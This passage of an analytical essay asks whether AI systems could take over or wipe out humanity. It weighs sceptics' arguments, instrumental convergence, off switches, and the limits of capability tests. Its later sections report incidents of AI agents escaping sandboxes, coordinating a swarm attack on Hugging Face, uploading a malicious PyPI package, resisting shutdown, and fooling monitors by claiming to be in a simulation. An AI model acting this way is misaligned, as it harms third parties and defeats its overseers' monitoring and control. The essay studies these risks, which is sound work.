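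How much an AI system could do therefore depends on what it starts with, and *AI 2027* is a poor example for Kaveh. Consensus-1 kills people only once its construction programme has grown so large that they are in its way. A system in charge of construction on that scale would arguably have taken over already. If Kaveh is right that killing everyone is impracticable, the people in the scenario would survive without regaining control. Secrecy also matters less if the owners of the factories want the work done, since customs officers have no reason to stop a shipment of solar panels that somebody ordered.

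Kaveh's conclusion is about extinction within this decade and "within the foreseeable future". The essay makes fast extinction look much less plausible than some scenarios suggest, but even its title is qualified with "probably".

### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes an AI system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. People today are biologically much the same as their distant ancestors but vastly more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a loss of control by keeping capable systems from acquiring power. They think new technology will spread slowly enough to give people time to do this.

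Their evidence for slow spread is good. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Caution is one reason newer methods spread slowly. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they have spotted the sepsis themselves.

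Electricity also spread slowly. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, its benefits hardly showed in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are more than two years old, so they are better evidence of how adoption starts than of how far it has got.

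Some work is also hard to speed up. The program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, but this took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly, and *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it won't necessarily keep behaving like earlier technologies. One reason it might differ is that a capable AI system could help a factory owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor couldn't do.

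Even if AI spreads as slowly as electricity did, the slow takeover that Kulveit and colleagues describe could still happen. It requires AI to become indispensable, but whether that takes five years or fifty matters little to their argument. Electrification took decades, and by the end hardly any factory could run without electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim much less than "never". They describe what they consider the median outcome, leave military AI out of their analysis, and write that they don't know what comes after the world they describe. They call catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero but nobody yet knows. In a later restatement, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems". The words "should be" imply that at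 least some of these limits depend on people, who could fail to impose them.

### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Perhaps extra intelligence eventually stops being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to this view when they argue that many important tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by chance, and that people are already close to the limit. They make two testable predictions: AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections, especially when the forecasters work in teams with simple tools.

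The mathematics of forecasting explains the idea. Suppose that, on all the information available, an event has probability $q$, and a forecaster announces probability $p$. Let $X$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-X)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Skill can reduce only the $(p-q)^2$ part. If $q$ is 80% and a good human forecaster says 70%, the expected error is $0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17$. Even a superintelligence could do no better than say 80%, and its expected error would still be 0.16, only about 6% lower.

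However, $q$ depends on what information is available. Someone who had read the private messages of every party leader would face a different $q$, probably closer to 0 or 1. An AI system could therefore forecast better by finding out more, even if it couldn't reason any better. Small advantages can also add up. A European roulette wheel gives the casino an edge of 2.7% on each bet, but after 10,000 equal bets on red the casino is more than 99% likely to be ahead.

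People are also far below the limit of what is possible at some tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) recounts how, within a year, AI went from never beating the weakest professional Go players to never losing to the strongest. It concludes that AI progress has no ceiling at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines far outperform people at chess, but expect this in relatively few real-world tasks. The AI proofs of October and November 2026 make mathematics look like another such task.

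Narayanan and Kapoor are right that existing experiments on persuasion are weak evidence. In one, the most that people stood to lose was a £20 bonus, which went to charity. Results with such low stakes tell us little about whether an AI could talk someone into betraying their country. But AI systems may not have to persuade anyone to act against their own interests, if they can make helping profitable.

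To conclude from diminishing returns that AI systems will never be able to take over, someone would have to show that the advantage they could gain from intelligence, speed, numbers and information combined will always be smaller than the advantage a takeover requires. Nobody has measured either advantage.

### What RAND could not rule out

RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy, made the most direct attempt to find out whether humanity is too hard to destroy. Its team was a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about the danger. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the study in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025).

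The team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. To test this, they examined how an AI system might exploit nuclear war, disease and climate change. They asked only whether an attempt could succeed, not whether an AI system would make one, and they counted an attempt as a success only if it killed every human being. That standard is demanding, because a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species.

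They concluded that a nuclear war would be catastrophic but would probably leave survivors, and that people could also survive an acceleration of ordinary climate change. But they judged an engineered pandemic to be a plausible extinction threat, though isolated communities would be a major obstacle, and they found that a deliberate and far more drastic change to the climate could leave people nowhere to live. Causing extinction in any of these ways would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident. Overall, Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about "though not completely out of the realm of possibility".

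A team of sceptics looked for a reason AI couldn't wipe out humanity and didn't find one that covered every case. This isn't evidence that extinction is likely, and Vermeer opposes halting AI development to prevent something so uncertain.

The team also listed four things an AI system would need in order to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt the goal of causing extinction.
2. It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
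3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people to support it.

Vermeer writes that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that somebody could plausibly build an AI system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally.

Taking control would require less than causing human extinction. An AI system wouldn't have to survive without people, because they would still be there to run the power stations. It would still need to control important physical systems and get a good deal of human cooperation, and these are serious obstacles. But people's spread across the planet would be less of an obstacle, because a few thousand free people on remote islands would not control humanity's future if AI systems controlled every large country.

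### Small groups that seized power

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns about such dangers, made a similar point in its reply to RAND, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. Conquerors seldom kill everyone, it argues, but show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. Its example is the Netherlands, a country of 9 million that surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people.

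The true ratio was somewhat higher, because other people died in the days of fighting before the surrender, but it was still far below 1%. The bigger problem is that Germany was not a small group. It had several times as many people as the Netherlands, and its army was already inside the country. The example shows that gaining control can take very few deaths, but not that anyone can do it without an army.

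Hernán Cortés is a closer comparison. He landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later the Aztec capital fell. He could not have taken it with the Spaniards alone, and most of the besieging army came from Tlaxcala and other peoples who had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The British East India Company grew in a similar way over a longer period. It began by trading, gained territory partly by backing one Indian ruler against another, and by the early nineteenth century had an army of some 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

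These cases disprove the rule that a small force with few resources of its own always loses to a large population, but they don't show how often it wins. We remember Cortés because he succeeded, and many similar expeditions failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four reached Mexico. Smallpox, which no general could have planned, also helped Cortés by killing a huge number of his opponents during the war.

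An AI system would be worse off than Cortés in some ways. His men could eat local food and carry their own weapons, whereas software depends on chips and electricity that people supply. But it might also have advantages he lacked, such as being able to copy itself and already managing a government's finances. People today have had much more warning about AI than the people of Tlaxcala had about Spain when they chose a side, which should help, although people today are at least as divided as the peoples of Mexico were.

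A population can vastly outnumber an intruder and still lose if some of its members think the intruder is useful against a rival.

### Power that people hand over

Many of the material obstacles matter only if AI systems have to take what they need. Astral Codex Ten considers how soon after human-level AI a system could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a year, with the condition "if given independent control of resources like labs and factories". Owners might well give AI systems that control if it made them rich.

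In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace finds many gaps in the argument that AI will destroy humanity. But her outline of that argument includes a gradual route, in which AI systems come to control the future without having to fight anyone, because their greater intelligence lets them accumulate more power and resources than people do. If the money and the contracts are legal, human workers keep Kaveh's supply chains running, which works in the AI systems' favour.

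Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control. They predict that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI, and that businesses will want this supervision because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their best example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo prospered while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which were less careful, dropped out.

Their essay also contains the main reasons for doubt. They say that a person who has to approve every decision usually ends up either approving without checking or losing out to a less safe competitor. They prefer lighter methods such as audits, monitoring and automatic cut-outs, which may well work better, but they admit that letting AI systems handle larger tasks from start to finish will be "an ever-present temptation". They also admit that the market did not make social media safe. It is harder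 to prove that a social media feed has harmed a society than to see who is responsible for a car crash. A gradual loss of influence to AI would be at least as hard to trace to any one product.

Narayanan himself foresees chief executives being able to leave most or all of a company's big decisions to AI, according to *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a forum post about an interview he gave. A chief executive who does this can still overrule the system, so it isn't a takeover. It could become one if the company, its lenders and its suppliers all came to depend on the AI's decisions and nobody could take back control of them.

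### Delay and permanent barriers

A shortage of factories or robots could delay an AI takeover, but the delay alone would not prevent it. Suppose AI systems controlled one thousandth of the world's industry and their share doubled every five years. They would control about half of it after nine doublings, or 45 years. If supply problems stretched each doubling to 20 years, reaching that share would take 180 years. These numbers are invented, and something else might stop the growth at any stage.

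Here is how the main obstacles compare.

| Obstacle | What kind it is | Could it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Signals, energy and materials have physical limits | Physical law | No, but people run the world under the same limits |
| Chance makes some events unpredictable | Partly a law of nature, partly missing information | Better information can reduce it, and it affects people too |
| Supply chains and power stations need human workers | Present condition | Yes, with better robots, or if people go on working in them |
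| People live all over the planet | Present condition | Not easily, but it protects against extinction more than loss of control |
| Organisations adopt new technology slowly | Present condition, partly policy | Yes, through competition or looser rules |
| Important decisions require human approval | Policy | Yes, whenever a government or company drops the requirement |
| People watch for trouble and fight back | Present condition and policy | Yes, if people become careless, divided or dependent |

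The physical laws are the only entirely permanent barriers in the table, and they don't rule out a takeover. People already run the world's governments, factories and armies, so the laws of physics allow somebody to run them. A sceptic would need to find a law that lets people do this but stops every possible machine from doing it, even with human help, and none of these sceptics has proposed one.

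Human resistance may be the strongest of the other barriers, especially if people use AI systems of their own, but it takes sustained effort. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), urges governments and developers to build better safety cultures and design systems to be secure from the start. People could follow that advice for a few years and then lose interest.

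Delay and resistance help each other, because a slow takeover gives people more time to notice it and respond. Forty years of delay would be extremely valuable, and people might use the time to make themselves much safer. But anyone who claims that AI systems will never take over also has to explain what would stop them after that.

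## Do AI motives or human control make takeover impossible?

Neither AI motives nor human control makes takeover impossible, although either might prevent one. An AI system with no interest in power would do no harm even if it could, and a system under firm human control wouldn't get the chance. LeCun relies on both ideas. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, he expects machines to become as intelligent as humans in every domain, as he told James Manyika of Google in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). He compares future AI systems to a staff of research assistants who may be cleverer than the scientists they work for, and says "we will still be their boss".

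### LeCun's argument about drives

LeCun has long argued that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation or other destructive emotions unless people build them in. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that stories about AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". They are right that intelligence doesn't automatically bring ambition. Many brilliant people don't want power, and the best chess programs have no ambitions.

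LeCun's more recent argument that AI is safe depends on developers building in the right drives. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving AI systems something like maternal instincts. LeCun replied that developers should hardwire AI systems so that they can only work towards the goals people give them, within guardrails. According to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, he considers submission to humans and empathy the essential guardrails, and would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. He called these guardrails the AI equivalent of "instinct or drives in animals and humans".

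Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, wants developers to build a "Scientist AI" that would try to work out what is true instead of pursuing goals in the world. He told Fortune (2026) that he is now very confident that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces LeCun's reply to Bengio, in which LeCun recommends "the exact opposite" because he thinks no system can do anything useful without an objective. LeCun also calls large language models "intrinsically unsafe" because, in his view, they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

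Most AI companies sell language models. LeCun sounded less worried about these models in Seoul, where Park reported him saying that developers can adjust them not to give dangerous answers. But even if he is right about everything, the motives of AI systems depend on which design developers choose. Two of the most eminent people in the field recommend opposite designs, and other developers are free to ignore both.

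### Instrumental convergence

The standard reply to LeCun is that an AI system could seek power without a drive for it. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals might all pursue them, an idea called instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell used it against both LeCun and Pinker in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that a machine would have reason to stay switched on even if it didn't fear death, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

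Suppose that a system will complete its task with probability $p$ if it stays on, and that there is a probability $q$ that somebody will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is $p(1-q)$. If it can prevent people from switching it off, its chance is $p$, which is an improvement of

$$p - p(1-q) = pq.$$

With $p = 90\%$ and $q = 5\%$, the chance of success rises from 85.5% to 90%. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or calculating more digits of pi. A system that always chose the action most likely to succeed would therefore stop people from switching it off if it could, even though nobody had given it the goal of surviving.

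If LeCun's guardrails subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the system's score for interfering with people, the system will leave the switch alone whenever $\lambda > pq$. Here any penalty above 0.045 is enough. So instrumental convergence shows why a system with only a task would need guardrails, but it doesn't refute LeCun's current position, because he already wants them.

Russell and LeCun still disagree about whether people can write guardrails that cover everything important. A guardrail that stops a car from running people over might not stop it from blocking an ambulance. Russell thinks that we can't specify an objective completely and correctly, so he wants to replace fixed objectives altogether. The systems that LeCun described to Manyika would search for a series of actions that leads to a desired state of the world. A thorough search will include actions that the designers never thought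 to prohibit.

Some sceptics, including Franzen, expect intelligent machines to develop good goals by themselves. Russell answers with what Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, making a self-driving car a better driver won't cause it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell agrees that it might understand this, but says it wouldn't care unless its goals counted those problems as bad. Con artists, for example, often understand their victims very well. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it counts against the claim that AI systems will never be able to take over, but it doesn't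 establish how often developers would produce a dangerous combination.

### Would AI systems pursue goals that relentlessly?

Russell wrote that machines will acquire these dangerous subgoals from "any objective we do build in". Grace doubts this because it assumes that the machine is a "utility maximiser", which always does whatever produces the most of what it values. She imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could be happy with red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals. For a utility maximiser, almost everyone is a potential rival, unless its goal is easy to satisfy or concerns only the near future.

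No real machine can be a perfect maximiser, since the necessary calculations are intractable. Grace describes a range of systems that runs from an ordinary thermostat, through one that might also open and close the windows, to one that would build a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Many useful machines could stay near the thermostat end. For example, a robot could tidy your house by following a huge number of rules such as "if you are in the hallway, move north". It would never look for new ways to keep the house tidy, so it would never discover harmful ones, such as getting rid of the people who live there.

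She also thinks customers may prefer such machines. Employers often choose people who reliably follow rules over people who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways. If maximisers are as hard to manage as Russell fears, they should cause minor trouble long before they cause a disaster, which would give buyers a reason to avoid them. This seems a strong point, though Grace adds that some of the harm will fall on people who didn't buy them, so the market will probably produce more maximisers than is good for society.

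Another worry is that AI systems will turn themselves into maximisers because inconsistent preferences leave them worse off. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples. It could keep paying to swap fruit and end up where it started. Grace points out that a fix might fail. If the system decided that oranges and pears were equally good, its preferences would still be circular. She admits that most such changes would probably make a system more consistent, but nobody knows how quickly or how far this would go.

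Even a strongly goal-directed system might be harmless if its goals were close enough to ours. Programs that learn from photographs can produce faces that nearly always look right, and Grace suggests that AI might learn human values equally well. She allows an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goals its developers want, since its real goals could be almost anything.

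One reassuring future Grace described in 2022 was a world in which most customers wanted systems like the early GPT models, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. Companies have since raced to build increasingly independent agents. An agent that books flights is still far from a utility maximiser, so her main doubt still applies. Nobody has measured how strongly economic pressure or training pushes AI systems towards maximising, or how far they could go before they became dangerous. But she also says that humans, who are not maximisers either, are already enough like them to be alarming.

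In another of her futures, AI systems trade shares, direct traffic, run a party's election campaign and make Walmart profitable, but have no desire to control the universe. That world might be safe from a sudden seizure of power, but it is also a plausible starting point for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which doesn't require any AI system to want power.

### The off switch

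If AI systems turn out to have bad motives, people might still be able to switch them off. Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell replies that a superintelligent system would already have thought of that and taken steps to prevent it. He says we could no more "just switch it off" than beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares. But a system could foresee being switched off and still be unable to prevent it. The comparison with Go, like the one with chess, also ignores what each side starts with, since the people who would switch the system off own the building and pay for its electricity.

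An off switch is useful only if people notice the problem in time, can manage without the system, and are willing to turn it off. People are less willing to turn off a system that is making them rich.

LeCun said in Seoul that with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. Flying is extremely safe partly because engineers investigated earlier crashes, and airliners still crash occasionally. People could learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but after a takeover they would no longer be able to apply the lessons. Pinker expects the "culture of safety in advanced societies" to deal with the risks. Russell replies that advanced societies also produced Chernobyl and Fukushima.

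LeCun told Forlini that the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' restrictions were "totally preventable". In his view, the agents did exactly what people had asked them to do, inside badly designed sandboxes (closed environments for running software safely). He added that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. He may well be right, and these incidents were nowhere near a takeover. But if labs with enormous budgets fail to stop accidents they could have prevented, we can't assume that everyone who ever runs a powerful AI system will do better.

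### What the undecidability result proves

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a theorem in 2021 that people sometimes cite as proof that nobody can control a superintelligent machine. It builds on Turing's proof about the halting problem. Suppose that someone has a procedure, Check, which can examine any program and its input and always tell correctly whether running it will harm people. Now take any program P:

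1. Write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where P can't affect anything, and then does something harmful.
2. If P finishes, the new program goes on to do harm. If P runs forever, the new program never reaches the harmful step.
3. Anyone who uses Check on the new program will therefore find out whether P finishes.

Check would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so Check cannot exist.

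The theorem rules out a perfect test for all possible programs, but people may still be able to control a particular one. Even Yampolskiy, who argues that nobody can fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can completely verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe. The board has nine squares, and each is empty or contains an X or an O, so there are at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ positions to check. For more complicated programs, people could use a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", as practical tools for the halting problem do, and run only the programs it approves. They would reject many harmless programs, but they would never run a harmful one as long as the approvals were correct.

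People can also control things they can't predict. For example, a programmer who can't tell whether a program will ever finish can add a counter that stops it after a million steps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that people can control any given system, either. Tic-tac-toe has exact rules that settle what counts as a mistake, but nobody has an equally exact definition of harm to humanity. A large AI system also has far too many possible inputs to check one by one. In a 2020 review, Yampolskiy found no proof that people can control highly capable AI even in principle.

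No test can correctly judge the safety of every program, so guaranteeing safety by testing programs in advance would require persuading the whole world to run only programs that people know how to verify.

### Every developer at every date

Even if LeCun's company builds AI systems that cannot break their guardrails, this would protect us only from systems built that way. LeCun originally claimed that AI won't have destructive emotions *unless* we build them in, and somebody might do that deliberately. A later owner might also remove the guardrails. Yampolskiy quotes a definition of the control problem that covers all advanced AI, on the grounds that a single uncontrolled system could be enough to pose a threat.

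A threat is not yet a takeover, since people would resist and might have other powerful AI systems on their side. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the systems capable of taking over would try to, and that people and their AI allies would fail to stop 1% of those attempts. If the two kinds of failure are independent, each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking over. With 5,000 such systems over the years, the chance that at least one succeeds is

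$$1 - 0.9999^{5000} \approx 39\%.$$

These numbers are invented, so the result is not a forecast. The real chance could be far lower, especially if everyone copied one well-tested design. It could also be higher, because a developer who is careless about an AI system's motives will probably be careless about its off switch too.

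## Can today's AI systems take over, and what do the tests show?

Today's AI systems almost certainly can't take over the world. They rely on people for chips, electricity and repairs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, judged in 2026 that some of the most capable posed little risk of catastrophe, mainly because their abilities were still limited. But there is less evidence for that judgement than you might expect, and it goes out of date within months.

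### How an inability argument works

In an inability argument, someone concludes that an AI system is safe because it lacks the capabilities needed to cause a given harm. You could argue in the same way that a stranger won't get into your locked house because he can't pick locks, without knowing anything about his character. Applied to a takeover, the argument has five steps, and each of them assumes something:

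1. List the routes to a takeover and the capabilities that each one needs. To seize power suddenly, AI systems might have to break into well-defended computers, avoid detection, pay for computing power and keep running while people try to shut them down. This step assumes that nobody has overlooked a route.
2. For every route, choose a capability that it can't do without, and design a test for it. The test must be no harder than the real thing, or a system could fail the test and still manage the takeover.
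3. Help the system do as well as it can, with good instructions, suitable software and repeated attempts. The assumption is that nobody else will find a much better way to get results from it.
4. Check that the system fails by a wide margin. The margin has to cover any improvements that people make after the test.
5. Conclude that the system cannot take over. This holds only while the system, its tools and its access stay roughly the same.

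A system can't follow a route to takeover if it lacks even one capability the route requires, so testers don't have to show that it is bad at everything. A slow takeover, in which AI systems gain control because they do ordinary work more cheaply than people, is much harder to test for. It requires them to be able to do ordinary work, and they already do a lot of it. It would also require a society that can't manage without them, which we don't have today, and no test of a single system can measure that dependence.

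An inability argument can also have the right conclusion but poor evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that the model had automated research in an important field.

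### What the assessments found

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It covers the most capable internal models that the companies shared with METR in those months. METR sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

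METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against security measures and monitoring. Such a deployment is far short of a takeover, but METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. It also left out indirect ways of undermining human control, so we can learn little from its findings about a slow takeover.

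The four companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims when it couldn't firmly defend them and they mattered little to its conclusions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, covers AI in general and similarly concludes that current systems lack the capabilities needed for a loss of control but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It adds that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

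Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is more detailed. Published in August, it covers the company's models up to 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic used only internally. In the section on misalignment, meaning that a system's goals or behaviour differ from what its developers intended, Anthropic argues from eight claims that the risk of catastrophe is low. The inability argument is in the first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Several of the others are about motives and safeguards, such as the claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that Anthropic's precautions would probably prevent the worst harm.

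In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described the risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists. According to the post, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

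In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

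This was a fairly light review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it didn't remove anything. Their reasoning still matters more than the word "low", because the reason they trusted most, among those Anthropic gave for thinking its models safe, gets weaker as the models improve.

They called the risk of catastrophe in general low. A sudden takeover by misaligned AI would be one kind of catastrophe, so its risk can't be higher than that.

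METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November, after METR had seen much more non-public information. It covers the danger that AI systems will automate research, including research on AI itself. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted parts of a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

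### Why failing a test proves less than passing one

If a system passes a fair test without cheating, it has the ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have brought it out. Say you think there is a 50% chance that a system can break into a certain kind of network, and that your test would reveal this ability, if it exists, with probability $e$. After a failed test, the chance that the system has the ability anyway is

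$$P(\text{able} \mid \text{failed}) = \frac{0.5(1-e)}{0.5(1-e)+0.5} = \frac{1-e}{2-e}.$$

With a very good test, where $e$ is 95%, the answer is about 5%. With a mediocre one, where $e$ is 60%, it is about 29%. If the test could never have revealed the ability, $e$ is 0 and the answer stays at 50%.

Nobody knows the true value of $e$ for a new model. It will be low if the instructions are poor, if the model lacks a tool that a real attacker would have, or if the testers stop too soon. A low success rate can also mislead people, because a system that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. This matters most for work that the system can practise in private, such as searching for flaws in software, because failed attempts in a real takeover might give it away.

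Tests can also become too easy. According to the blog post on Anthropic's report, the company's best task-based tests for automated research have saturated (models now score too close to the top for the tests to show much about what the models can't do). Anthropic still rated that risk as low, but less confidently than before.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently because of it. METR (2026) raised this problem in its March review of Anthropic's case for the safety of Claude Opus 4.6. METR still considered the risk very low, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without a major incident. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had a similar worry about the safety document for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, and asked, if that model were deceptive, "wouldn't you have observed the same things you're reporting here?" The writer strongly doubted that Opus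 4 was dangerous, but said very little of this doubt came from the document's evidence.

If a model deliberately hid an ability, $e$ could be close to zero for that model, however carefully people designed the test. The model would need a reason to hide the ability and the skill to do so consistently, so this is a smaller worry for weak systems than for strong ones. Inability arguments therefore become less reliable as systems get stronger, which is when they matter most.

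Testing one agent doesn't show what a thousand can do together. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit software flaws. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) recounts that the models found an unknown flaw in the system meant to contain them and got onto the internet. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had improvised a message board and used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, an AI company. They divided the work, and some ran experiments that put their own scores at risk because the results might help the group. The attack caused no catastrophic harm, but testers who had examined each agent alone would not have seen any of this coordination.

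### What happened on the real internet

In September 2026 Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems. The company had screened about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. All four incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the model had to retrieve a secret piece of data. The model was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had given it access.

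Claude Mythos 5 caused the most worrying incident. It tried to get an email address, which required a phone number, so it looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider, opened an account on PyPI, the public repository most Python software comes from, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

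This takes considerable skill, but it also shows how far the model was from a takeover, since it couldn't pay for a phone number. Anthropic found no sign in the four incidents that the models had coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond the exercise or tried to evade oversight.

The incidents reflect worse on the tests. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitoring systems, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time. In the recreated PyPI scenario, they did harm only after stating that the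 environment was simulated. They were right, so nobody can be sure what they would have done on the real internet.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a similar experience with Mythos 5, except that it had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The institute later replayed the scenario with newer Claude models and reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that they attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from the newer models being better at recognising tests.

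Another Anthropic report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), describes cases from the company's tests and its own use of Claude. Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some that belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

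Getting round a restriction on a website is trivial compared with taking over the world, so these cases do little to weaken the claim that today's AI systems can't take over. They are more relevant to what happens when AI systems no longer lack that ability. People would then have to rely on the models' motives and on monitoring, and both failed in small ways in these cases.

### Dario Amodei's warning about the internet

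In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could, in 6 to 12 months, be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked computers under one controller. Amodei put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expected it to grow if AI became more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

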